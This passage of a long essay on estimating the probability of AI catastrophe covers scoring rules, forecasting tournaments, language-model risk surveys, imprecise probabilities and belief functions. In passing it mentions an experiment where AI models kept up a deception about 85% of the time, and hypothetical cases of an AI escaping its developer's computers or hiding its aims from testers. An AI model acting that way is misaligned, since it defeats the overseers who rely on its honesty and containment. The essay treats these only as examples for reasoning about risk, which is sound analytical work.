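Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 30% will average 0.21. One who is equally well calibrated, but says 80% on some days and 10% on the rest, will average 0.11. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more severely, and the penalty is infinite if she gave the outcome a probability of zero.

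Narayanan and Kapoor think this severity inflates forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance scores −13.8 if it happens, compared with −4.6 if she had said 1%. So in their view, a forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 10% has an incentive to report the higher figure. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the rule rewards her for reporting the mean, which is about 5% if she considers the two figures equally likely. That is her probability for the event, just as about 20% was the right answer for the two urns, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted her forecast.

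### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against track records is a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each would have to answer about a trillion.

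To see why, let ε be G's lower limit, here 0.01. The limit affects only a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions it worsens her expected logarithmic score by an amount proportional to ε, and her Brier score by an amount proportional to ε². Over all questions, the average gap is therefore proportional to ε² or ε³. Meanwhile, luck makes an average over N questions vary by roughly √(0.1/N). The gap shows up only once N is large enough to make that variation smaller than the gap:

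Logarithmic score: N ~ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: N ~ 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion

These rough figures leave out constants. With the constants included, the answers are about two billion and two trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor somewhat understate their result.

The numbers are so large because the comparison gives F and G different questions, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck in which events happened. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99% of questions where they agree. F would then need only about 100,000 questions to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than G.

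Someone who suspected G of having a lower limit could also ignore her other forecasts and look only at the events to which she gave 1%. Suppose there are 300 of these, all independent, and none has happened. If 1% had been right each time, the chance of this would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

This is just below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, so 300 questions are already enough to reject her 1%.

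This test is more reliable the more she overestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. In that case, there is a 99.97% chance that none of the 300 events will happen, so the test would almost certainly detect the overestimation. G's overestimation is harder to detect because the true probabilities below her limit average 0.5%. Detecting it with any reliability would take about 3,000 of her 1% forecasts, still far fewer than a hundred million. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling the overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable", though they are right that it would hardly affect a forecaster's overall score.

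The test works only if the 300 events are independent. If they are the failures of 300 banks in the same year, one financial crisis could bring down most of them, and we might learn little more from a quiet year than from a single question. The test also can't support very low estimates. By the rule of three, if none of the 300 events occurs, the true rate could still be almost 1%, and we would need about three million events without an occurrence to support a rate of one in a million. Someone who puts the risk of AI extinction that low can't point to her record either.

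Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% probability to each of 300 events, such as coups, dam failures and bank collapses, and passes the test because about three of them happened. We would know that she doesn't habitually overestimate the probability of rare events, and that she can recognise a 1% risk when she can look up, say, how often dams fail. But she can't look up how often companies lose control of superintelligent AI, so she must estimate that risk in some other way, which the test didn't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

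We would learn more about her views on extinction if she failed the test than if she passed. A habit of saying 1% about things that practically never happen could easily affect her extinction forecast too, but she could pass just by knowing about dams, which wouldn't help her forecast extinction.

### The 2022 tournament and the pace of AI

Researchers can investigate whether accuracy on short-term questions predicts accuracy on long-term ones. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The organisers asked them 172 questions and encouraged them to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

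Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone should take these figures too seriously. But they say that anyone who does should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that experts in a subject predict less well than people trained in forecasting. The early results don't bear this out for AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known, including four on AI:

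| Result that AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

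On average, superforecasters had given these results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were surprised, but superforecasters were considerably more so.

The four AI results are only weak evidence that the experts understood AI better. Experts may expect faster progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be a field where progress was fast. Experts also expected too much of climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The four AI results also share a cause, the general pace of AI development, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

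Newer evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Some expert forecasts were also far off. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

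Alexander regards AI as an anomaly where the methods that work everywhere else seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that forecasting skill may not carry over from one field to another. But the skill carried over badly to AI, which undermines their reason for preferring superforecasters on that subject.

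The forecasters who did best on AI were those who expected fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped to write and that many readers had thought wildly fast. They found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. Their forecast was too fast, but much closer than that of the researchers who had not expected a famous proof until the 2050s.

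By the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor accept for AI milestones, AI experts have earned somewhat more trust than superforecasters about when powerful AI will arrive. This doesn't show that the experts' 3% estimate of extinction is nearer the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Suppose the superforecasters had assumed a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and now raised it to 95%, changing nothing else. Their estimate of extinction would rise only to 0.72%. Most of the eightfold gap would remain, because it concerns what happens after powerful AI arrives. The superforecasters might also decide that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but no benchmark shows how much difference that makes.

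The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions was correlated with beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants were about as worried as the others. But participants differed little in accuracy, which would make a real link hard to detect. For now, neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. More questions will have answers in 2030.

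### When forecasters agree

The Institute also found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. So agreement among many forecasters on a probability of catastrophe might seem to support that probability. AI systems now provide an example of such agreement.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question had no end date. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%.

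Averaging improves accuracy by cancelling errors, but it can't cancel an error that everyone shares. If n forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent forecasters, and even at 0.1 they would be worth fewer than ten. A shared error would move all the answers together without changing their range, so the narrow range doesn't show that the correlation is low.

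The models probably share errors. Developers train them on overlapping text, which includes the published results of surveys on this same question. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may reflect an average of what people have written. If the models would produce an answer of 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 40%, their agreement is not evidence for either figure.

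Two of Kauk's results fit that explanation less well. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave ranges with higher upper ends, although their best estimates barely changed. Capable models may have some information about what AI can do, or they may have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and repeating the questions. If the models still converged on 10%, their agreement would be stronger evidence.

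Human forecasters have a milder form of the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with people who worry about existential risk. The 2022 tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-term forecasts, because scoring those forecasts against events would have meant waiting until 2100. Now that the medians are public, participants in a future tournament could do well by staying close to them. The range of estimates would then shrink without anyone having learned anything about AI.

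### Can anything show the number to be wrong?

A Cosmos Institute essay makes the more fundamental objection that no outcome could count against someone's p(doom). If AI turns out well, a person whose p(doom) was 30% can say that she gave this a 70% chance, and if it turns out badly, she can say that she warned everyone. The essay therefore calls the number "not even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for claims too far removed from evidence to be refuted.

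Tomorrow's weather can't refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain either, since no single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 1. But an outcome can favour one forecaster over another. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2036, and another gives 1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given a 10% probability to what happened, and the second 99%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then think the second about ten times as likely to have been right. So p(doom) can be tested in principle, provided the forecaster gives a date.

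The objection is stronger against the moderate estimates that get most of the attention. If the two forecasters had said 10% and 1%, a safe decade would favour the lower figure by only 99 to 90, which is almost no evidence. Human extinction would favour the higher figure, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Cosmos Institute would rather have researchers make narrower claims that could be proven false, such as that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour. Forecasters who defend p(doom) mostly agree that such claims are valuable, but they think the number itself is also useful for communication, accountability and updating.

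Forecasters argue that numbers communicate risk more clearly than words. When an analyst asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases such as "probably" and "highly unlikely", their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people interpret numbers differently too, citing Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Experts were bewildered, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower. But this example seems to favour the forecasters, because if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving the number, her listeners would have wrongly assumed that she saw very little danger.

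Holding forecasters to account works well when the outcome is known soon. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while several commentators were writing that an invasion was unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February, and anyone could compare the forecasts with the articles. But people can hold a forecaster of AI catastrophe to account only for her nearer-term predictions. If AI progress surprises her every year, she loses credibility when she says that powerful AI is far off, but her estimate of what such AI would do goes largely unexamined.

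The use in updating seems the most promising, because coherence limits how far a piece of evidence can move anyone. By Bayes' rule, if E is the evidence and C the catastrophe:

P(C | E) ≤ P(C) / P(E)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These three numbers are inconsistent. Because she gives the attack a 1% chance, it can multiply her estimate by at most 100, to one in 10,000. If she keeps the other two numbers, her present estimate has to be at least one in 100,000, ten times what she says it is. A critic couldn't have found this inconsistency if she had only called the risk "negligible". She has to change at least one of the numbers, but the inconsistency alone doesn't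 show which one is wrong.

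## Ranges, belief functions and refusing a number

If no ground fixes a single probability of AI catastrophe, a forecaster can choose one by judgment, give a range, report how much evidence she has on each side, or decline to give a number. Her choice should depend partly on whether she is uncertain because the outcome is random or because she lacks information.

Risk analysts call uncertainty from randomness "aleatoric" and uncertainty from ignorance "epistemic". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. A player has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and has no idea what is on the other three. She could find out by turning the die over, but studying it won't tell her which face will come up, because the throw is random.

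Lohn thinks ignorance will dominate forecasts of AI catastrophe for some time. In one experiment, AI models kept up a deception about 85% of the time, which is a usable frequency for that experiment. But experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

### Imprecise probability

Lohn's die has between one and four stars, so the chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. A player with an imprecise probability keeps all four numbers instead of settling on one, as a player with a precise credence would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. The range runs from the lowest probability on the committee to the highest, here from 17% to 67%. Taken literally, Hubinger's "more than 10%" is also an imprecise probability, with a range from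 10% to 100%. The idea goes back at least to Keynes, who denied that we can put a number on the probability of every argument, according to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

A range can express how much evidence a forecaster has. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another is new and may be biased. She might say 50% for both, although she knows far more about the old coin. With ranges, she could say "very close to 50%" for the old coin and "anywhere from 0% to 100%" for the new one. Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference lies in how she would react to new evidence. By Laplace's rule, one more head would take her from 50% to 50.5% for the old coin, but to 67% for the new one. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why she might prefer to bet on the old coin.

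Many people prefer bets with known chances. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No precise probabilities fit both choices. Someone who prefers red to blue must think red more likely. Yellow wins under both "blue or yellow" and "red or yellow", so someone who prefers the first must think blue more likely than red. Both choices make sense if people hold a range of probabilities for blue and dislike bets with unknown chances. Another explanation is that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of having an advantage.

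However, the width of a range doesn't reliably measure ignorance. If one trustworthy witness says a coin favours heads and another says it favours tails, the range may be wide because the evidence conflicts, even if there is plenty of it.

To update a range, each member of the committee applies Bayes' rule separately. Suppose the members' probabilities of AI catastrophe run from 1% to 40%. Then an AI system escapes its developer's computers, and they all consider such an escape three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The lowest probability rises to 3% and the highest to 67%, so the range widens. Stronger evidence would narrow it. If the evidence were 1,000 times as likely with a catastrophe coming, the range would run from 91% to 99.9%.

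### Ranges that never narrow and choices left open

A forecaster who wants to assume nothing might start with every probability from 0 to 1, but she would then learn nothing from the escape. A committee member at 0.34% would move to 1%, one at 25% to 50% and one at 97% to 99%. Together, the members would still cover everything from 0 to 1, even if the evidence were much stronger. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder suggests in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it is quite a general problem for people who want their ranges to include every credence compatible with the evidence.

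The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by it. He thought that complete ignorance was a trivial state, seldom useful, and that a range just short of it could still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that nobody should ever start with the full range. Another proposal is to expel committee members who had considered the evidence extremely improbable. All these solutions require the forecaster to choose where her range ends. A range from 0.01% to 40% is very different from one that starts at 1%, and she needs grounds for the lower limit just as she would for a single number.

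A range may also fail to settle a decision. Suppose a company can pay £1 million for a safeguard that would prevent a £20 million loss from an AI failure. The safeguard is worth buying, on average, if the probability of failure is above 5%. If the range is 10% to 40%, the safeguard is worth buying at every probability in it, so a precise figure would not change the decision. If the range is 1% to 40%, the expected saving is between £0.2 million and £8 million, so the safeguard is worth buying at some probabilities in the range but not at others.

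Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that this indecision can lead to foolish choices. In a version of his example, someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin whose bias you don't know. On the first bet, you lose £10 if the coin lands heads and win £15 if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. If your probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from a loss of £10 to a gain of £15, so you may refuse each one. But if you accepted both, you would win £5 for certain.

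Elga claimed that no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others pointed out a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. But that rule gives strange results in other cases, and some philosophers think refusing both bets can be reasonable. Hill (2018) defends a different approach, in which people need more confidence in a belief before acting on it when the stakes are higher. This may be sensible, but the stakes in a catastrophe are so high that few beliefs may be held confidently enough to act on.

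### Belief and plausibility

Lohn recommends reporting separate figures for the evidence on each side. He uses a theory that the mathematician Glenn Shafer published in 1976, building on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster. In this theory, "belief" in an outcome is the strength of the evidence for it, and "plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

In Lohn's courtroom example, Mrs Peacock accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, and the jury considers her 80% reliable. Her accusation gives the jury an 80% belief in his guilt but not a 20% belief in his innocence, because he may be guilty even if she is unreliable. With no evidence in his favour, the plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

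Lohn writes an expert's opinion about AI as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and they determine the other figures:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The triplet for a star on the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], since one face has a star, two don't and three are hidden. The belief is therefore 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. The probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces.

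The formula for probability relies on the assumption that hidden faces resemble visible ones. Treating "star" and "blank" as equally likely on each hidden face would give 42% instead, and Laplace's rule of succession would give 37%. Calculating belief and plausibility doesn't require choosing among these assumptions about the hidden faces, but turning them into a probability does.

Lohn shows that an expert who says "25%" could have very different triplets in mind. One is [0.25, 0.75, 0], for which belief and plausibility are both 25%. An expert with this triplet claims to understand the risk completely, as if it were a draw from an urn in which one ball in four is black. A policymaker who trusts this expert has no reason to wait for more research, because the only uncertainty left is chance.

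With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. This expert has almost no evidence either way, and the 25% is only the ratio between two tiny amounts. If the certainty of no catastrophe rose from 0.003 to 0.019, the probability would fall to 5%. A policymaker should conclude that catastrophe is entirely possible, that the 25% is fragile and that research could be very valuable.

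Lohn adds that some experts may say "probability" when they mean belief. Such an expert's triplet might be [0.25, 0, 0.75], with a belief of 25% and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn's formula for probability fails here, giving 100% because the expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. The formula would also make Colonel Mustard certainly guilty, although Lohn writes that the probability of guilt is above 80% by an unknown amount.

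Triplets may help to locate a disagreement. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together a group concerned about AI extinction, whose estimate was 25%, and a group of sceptics, whose estimate was 0.1%. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked them for triplets. The arguments they gave suggest their beliefs did differ. The concerned group thought it important that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to be slow.

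### Combining experts who conflict

Lohn's method runs into trouble when experts disagree. He imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen. If they represent certainty, the experts contradict each other to this extent:

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

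Dempster's rule discards this conflict and scales up what is left. Yager's rule, another popular method, counts the conflict as ignorance. The analyst may also discount the experts, for example by treating each as 30% reliable and assigning the remaining 70% to ignorance. Dempster's and Yager's rules are both for experts with independent evidence. If the two experts have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which here means taking geometric means of their figures.

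| How the analyst reads the remaining 85% and 80% | Method | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty in no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty in no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty in no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty in no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
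| Certainty in no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two opinions therefore give a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Dempster's 4.2% also depends on a hidden prior. Lohn notes that Bayes' rule gives the same figure, but it does so only if both experts started from a prior of 50%, which would mean that each had found evidence against catastrophe. If they had started from 1%, their 15% and 20% would both reflect evidence *for* catastrophe, and combining them would give 81%.

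Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming and accepts that some combinations are paradoxical. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis they both allow.

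Lohn also concedes that belief and plausibility are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. Analysts have had less practice at estimating them, so their estimates might be less accurate. But it may be easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert says. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and he advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. Those questions seem useful even to someone who distrusts the arithmetic.

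### The reply that every choice implies a number

Bayesians object that a range only postpones the choice of a number. The company still has to decide whether to buy the £1 million safeguard, and if it doesn't, it acts as if the chance of failure were below 5%, whatever range its managers report. The managers might as well choose their number openly, then check that their other decisions are consistent with it. Using a single number would also keep them from refusing two bets that together guarantee a profit.

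A single choice reveals very little about the probability behind it, though. The company's refusal is consistent with any probability from 0 to 5%, and also with its managers having been unable to decide and done nothing. A small discount can distinguish indecision from a judgment that the two options are equally good. A discount of £1 should persuade managers who think the safeguard is worth exactly its price, but it won't persuade managers who are undecided because their range of probabilities is wide.

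The Bayesian reply is more convincing as a guide to action than as an answer to sceptics, because one company's need to act on a number gives nobody else a reason to accept it. Cosmos Institute complains that firms assign precise probabilities to unprecedented events because they have spreadsheet cells to fill. The firms then treat the figure as rough shorthand when challenged, but as a serious input when they calculate.

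### Events that depend on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of human history, because growing knowledge strongly influences it and we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. The blogger vmasrani sets out this argument and applies it to forecasts about AI in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*. Popper accepted predictions of what would happen under given conditions. He ruled out predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

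The physicist David Deutsch extends the argument to probabilities. In a sentence that Zender quotes, he says no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" if new knowledge will significantly affect it. Interviewed by Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he gave the example of someone in 1900 forecasting how people would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody could have predicted nuclear power without already having the idea. Even a forecaster who had known it was coming might have concluded that the world would stop burning fossil fuels, because he couldn't have foreseen the movement against nuclear energy. According to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, he adds that we can't calculate expected utilities because we don't know what outcomes are possible or what options we will have.

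AI catastrophe fits his description, since it depends on what researchers discover about building and controlling AI. In his view, a range is no better than a single number. He rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. But he accepts a probability that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because a good explanation supports it.

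*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a less radical paper, also emphasises outcomes that nobody has imagined. It argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't list what might go wrong. It proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. A US government programme already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism, and has had them estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium in Atlanta. Scenarios like these could reduce the number of unimagined dangers, although an underwriter with no data would still rely on judgment.

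The main objection to Deutsch is that his argument rules out too much. Nobody can predict what a drug trial will discover, but roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and investors sensibly use that rate. A forecaster can also give a probability to a broad category without knowing what it will contain. Someone in 1900 could have considered how likely it was that an unknown source of energy would be in wide use by 2000. "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" together cover every possibility, including ones nobody has thought of.

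Max Daniel, a researcher, raised the related objection that forecasts of AI and of the climate differ only in degree, since people predict global warming decades ahead even though new technology will affect it. vmasrani replies that climate forecasts rely on physical laws, which always hold, whereas AI forecasts extrapolate trends, and trends stop. This is a real difference, but the laws only determine how much warming a given amount of emissions causes. How much people emit by 2100 depends partly on inventions nobody has made yet.

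Deutsch also makes claims about the future effects of knowledge, telling Walker that only its rapid growth will save civilisation and that holding it back would be a recipe for destruction. He can say these claims follow from a good explanation, but people who fear AI think they have good explanations too. His argument is more persuasive as a warning that a probability may have weak grounds. The forecaster of 1900 could have put a meaningful number on an unknown source of energy, but would have had very little to support it.

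### What the threefold classification assumes

When Narayanan and Kapoor ask what grounds a probability of AI catastrophe has, they assume that such an event can have a probability and that evidence could support it. Deutsch denies this. In their classification, Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that a credence needs more than coherence before anyone else should rely on it, which is incompatible with the view that a coherent number is good enough because everyone has to act.

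*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* classifies the grounds for probability estimates as inductive, deductive or subjective. This classification doesn't require an estimate to be a single number, though most of the paper's examples produce one. A footnote says that a forecaster's true belief tends to be "a wide range", and the paper also recommends that governments adopt policies compatible with a range of estimates. The classification therefore fits best with imprecise probability, in which evidence can limit what a person may reasonably believe without narrowing it to one figure.

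On that view, showing that no ground supports 10% is not enough. Evidence too weak to distinguish 1% from 10% might still rule out one in a billion, or 99.99%. But a forecaster who wants to rule out either figure would have to support the limits of her range with frequencies, a model or judgment, and a sceptic could challenge those limits in the same way as a single number.

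## Is the threefold classification sound?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reaches its conclusion by elimination. Narayanan and Kapoor list three ways to support an estimate, argue that two of them, frequencies and models, fail for AI extinction, and treat the third as guesswork. This argument works only if the list is complete and critics can test each ground separately. It also matters whether an estimate's class helps anyone judge its accuracy, since people usually trust a number less when they hear that it is "subjective".

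### Candidates for a fourth ground

Symmetry is the easiest candidate to place. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled pack is 1 in 2, a diamond 1 in 4 and an ace 1 in 13. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses these as examples of different probabilities backed by equally reliable reasoning. Nobody needs a record of past draws, because shuffling gives every card the same chance of being drawn. That is a very simple model of the draw, so these probabilities belong in the model-based class. Where nobody knows of anything like a shuffle, indifference gives conflicting answers, as it did for the cube factory, and so gives a sceptic little reason to accept any one of them.

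A forecaster's track record is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss it as a way to defend subjective estimates, but they also contrast it with frequencies and models, because the forecaster points to her skill at other predictions instead of explaining this one. Their "subjective" class thus includes both the nurse whose 30% predictions came true 31 times in 100 and a stranger with a hunch. A sceptic has good reason to treat them differently. Beard and colleagues describe Roger Cooke's systematic method for doing so, which tests experts on questions whose answers are known or easy to find, then gives more weight to those who did well. In several studies, its predictions were more accurate than a simple average.

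A record of this kind should have its own class, but adding one helps little with estimates of AI catastrophe. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success at short-term prediction relates to success at long-term prediction. They also report that superforecasters did considerably worse on events more than 12 months away.

The remaining candidate is a theoretical argument that experiments support. Suppose a theory of how AI could escape control predicts that systems trained in a certain way will hide their aims from testers, and experimenters then find that most such systems do. A forecaster might defend the claim that this result is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. She would then have grounds for multiplying her odds of catastrophe by four, but no grounds for the odds she started with.

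Tonn and Stiefel's "evidential reasoning" is based on this idea. As Beard and colleagues explain it, an assessor reports how much each piece of evidence changes her beliefs but leaves out her prior, so that others can judge the evidence for themselves. She might decide that human adaptability gives 30% support to the claim that we will survive the next 1,000 years and 10% to the claim that we won't, with the other 60% uncommitted, much as in Lohn's triplets. Gowers has a similar aim when he hopes to "nudge" readers towards taking extinction seriously.

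Arguments like these don't need a new source of numbers, because the experiments supply frequencies and the theory a model. But they support a change in a probability, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor ask only what supports its level. A sceptic who accepts the factor of four has to become more worried, even if she still has no reason to believe 10%.

### Overlap between the classes

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that their three categories are separate. They combine two of them in the case of asteroids, treat AI's lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, as Knight would have, and accept that even a car insurer chooses a reference class by intuition.

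The judgment-based class also differs from the other two in what it describes. If judgment merely spares a forecaster from showing her basis, as they argue, then "inductive" and "deductive" describe where an estimate comes from, while "subjective" describes how much of that origin she has revealed. The nurse's estimate is inductive in origin and subjective in presentation. A critic who calls an estimate subjective may mean that it has no basis or only that nobody has stated the basis.

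Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the probabilities available to the engineers of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986, were more objective than those of people who worry about AI only in degree. He says that there were no large statistical trials of the shuttle, and that risk managers often have to extract imprecise, contested probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments. He is right that neither case offers a clean frequency. But the engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on how it behaved in the cold, which is far better evidence than anyone has about what a superintelligent AI would do.

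### Class and accuracy

The shuttle also shows that a judgment can be roughly right. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. The chance of at least two disasters would have been 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. Feynman surveyed the engineers while investigating the Challenger explosion, so hindsight may have raised their estimate.

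Frequencies sometimes support very little. Beard and colleagues report that a researcher named Love compared two statistical estimates of how often the Earth suffers a geomagnetic storm as strong as the one in 1859. He concluded only that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Beard and colleagues' ratings for rigour also overlap across the classes. They rate well-adapted scientific models above expert surveys and simple models below them, so someone who knows only that an estimate comes from a model can't tell whether it is better than an expert's opinion.

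### The gain-of-function dispute

The clearest evidence that class doesn't predict accuracy comes from two estimates of the same risk. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading between mammals. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and gave a sample calculation for influenza. A laboratory worker first has to catch the virus, and the infection then has to spread out of control:

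P(pandemic) = P(infection) × P(spread | infection)

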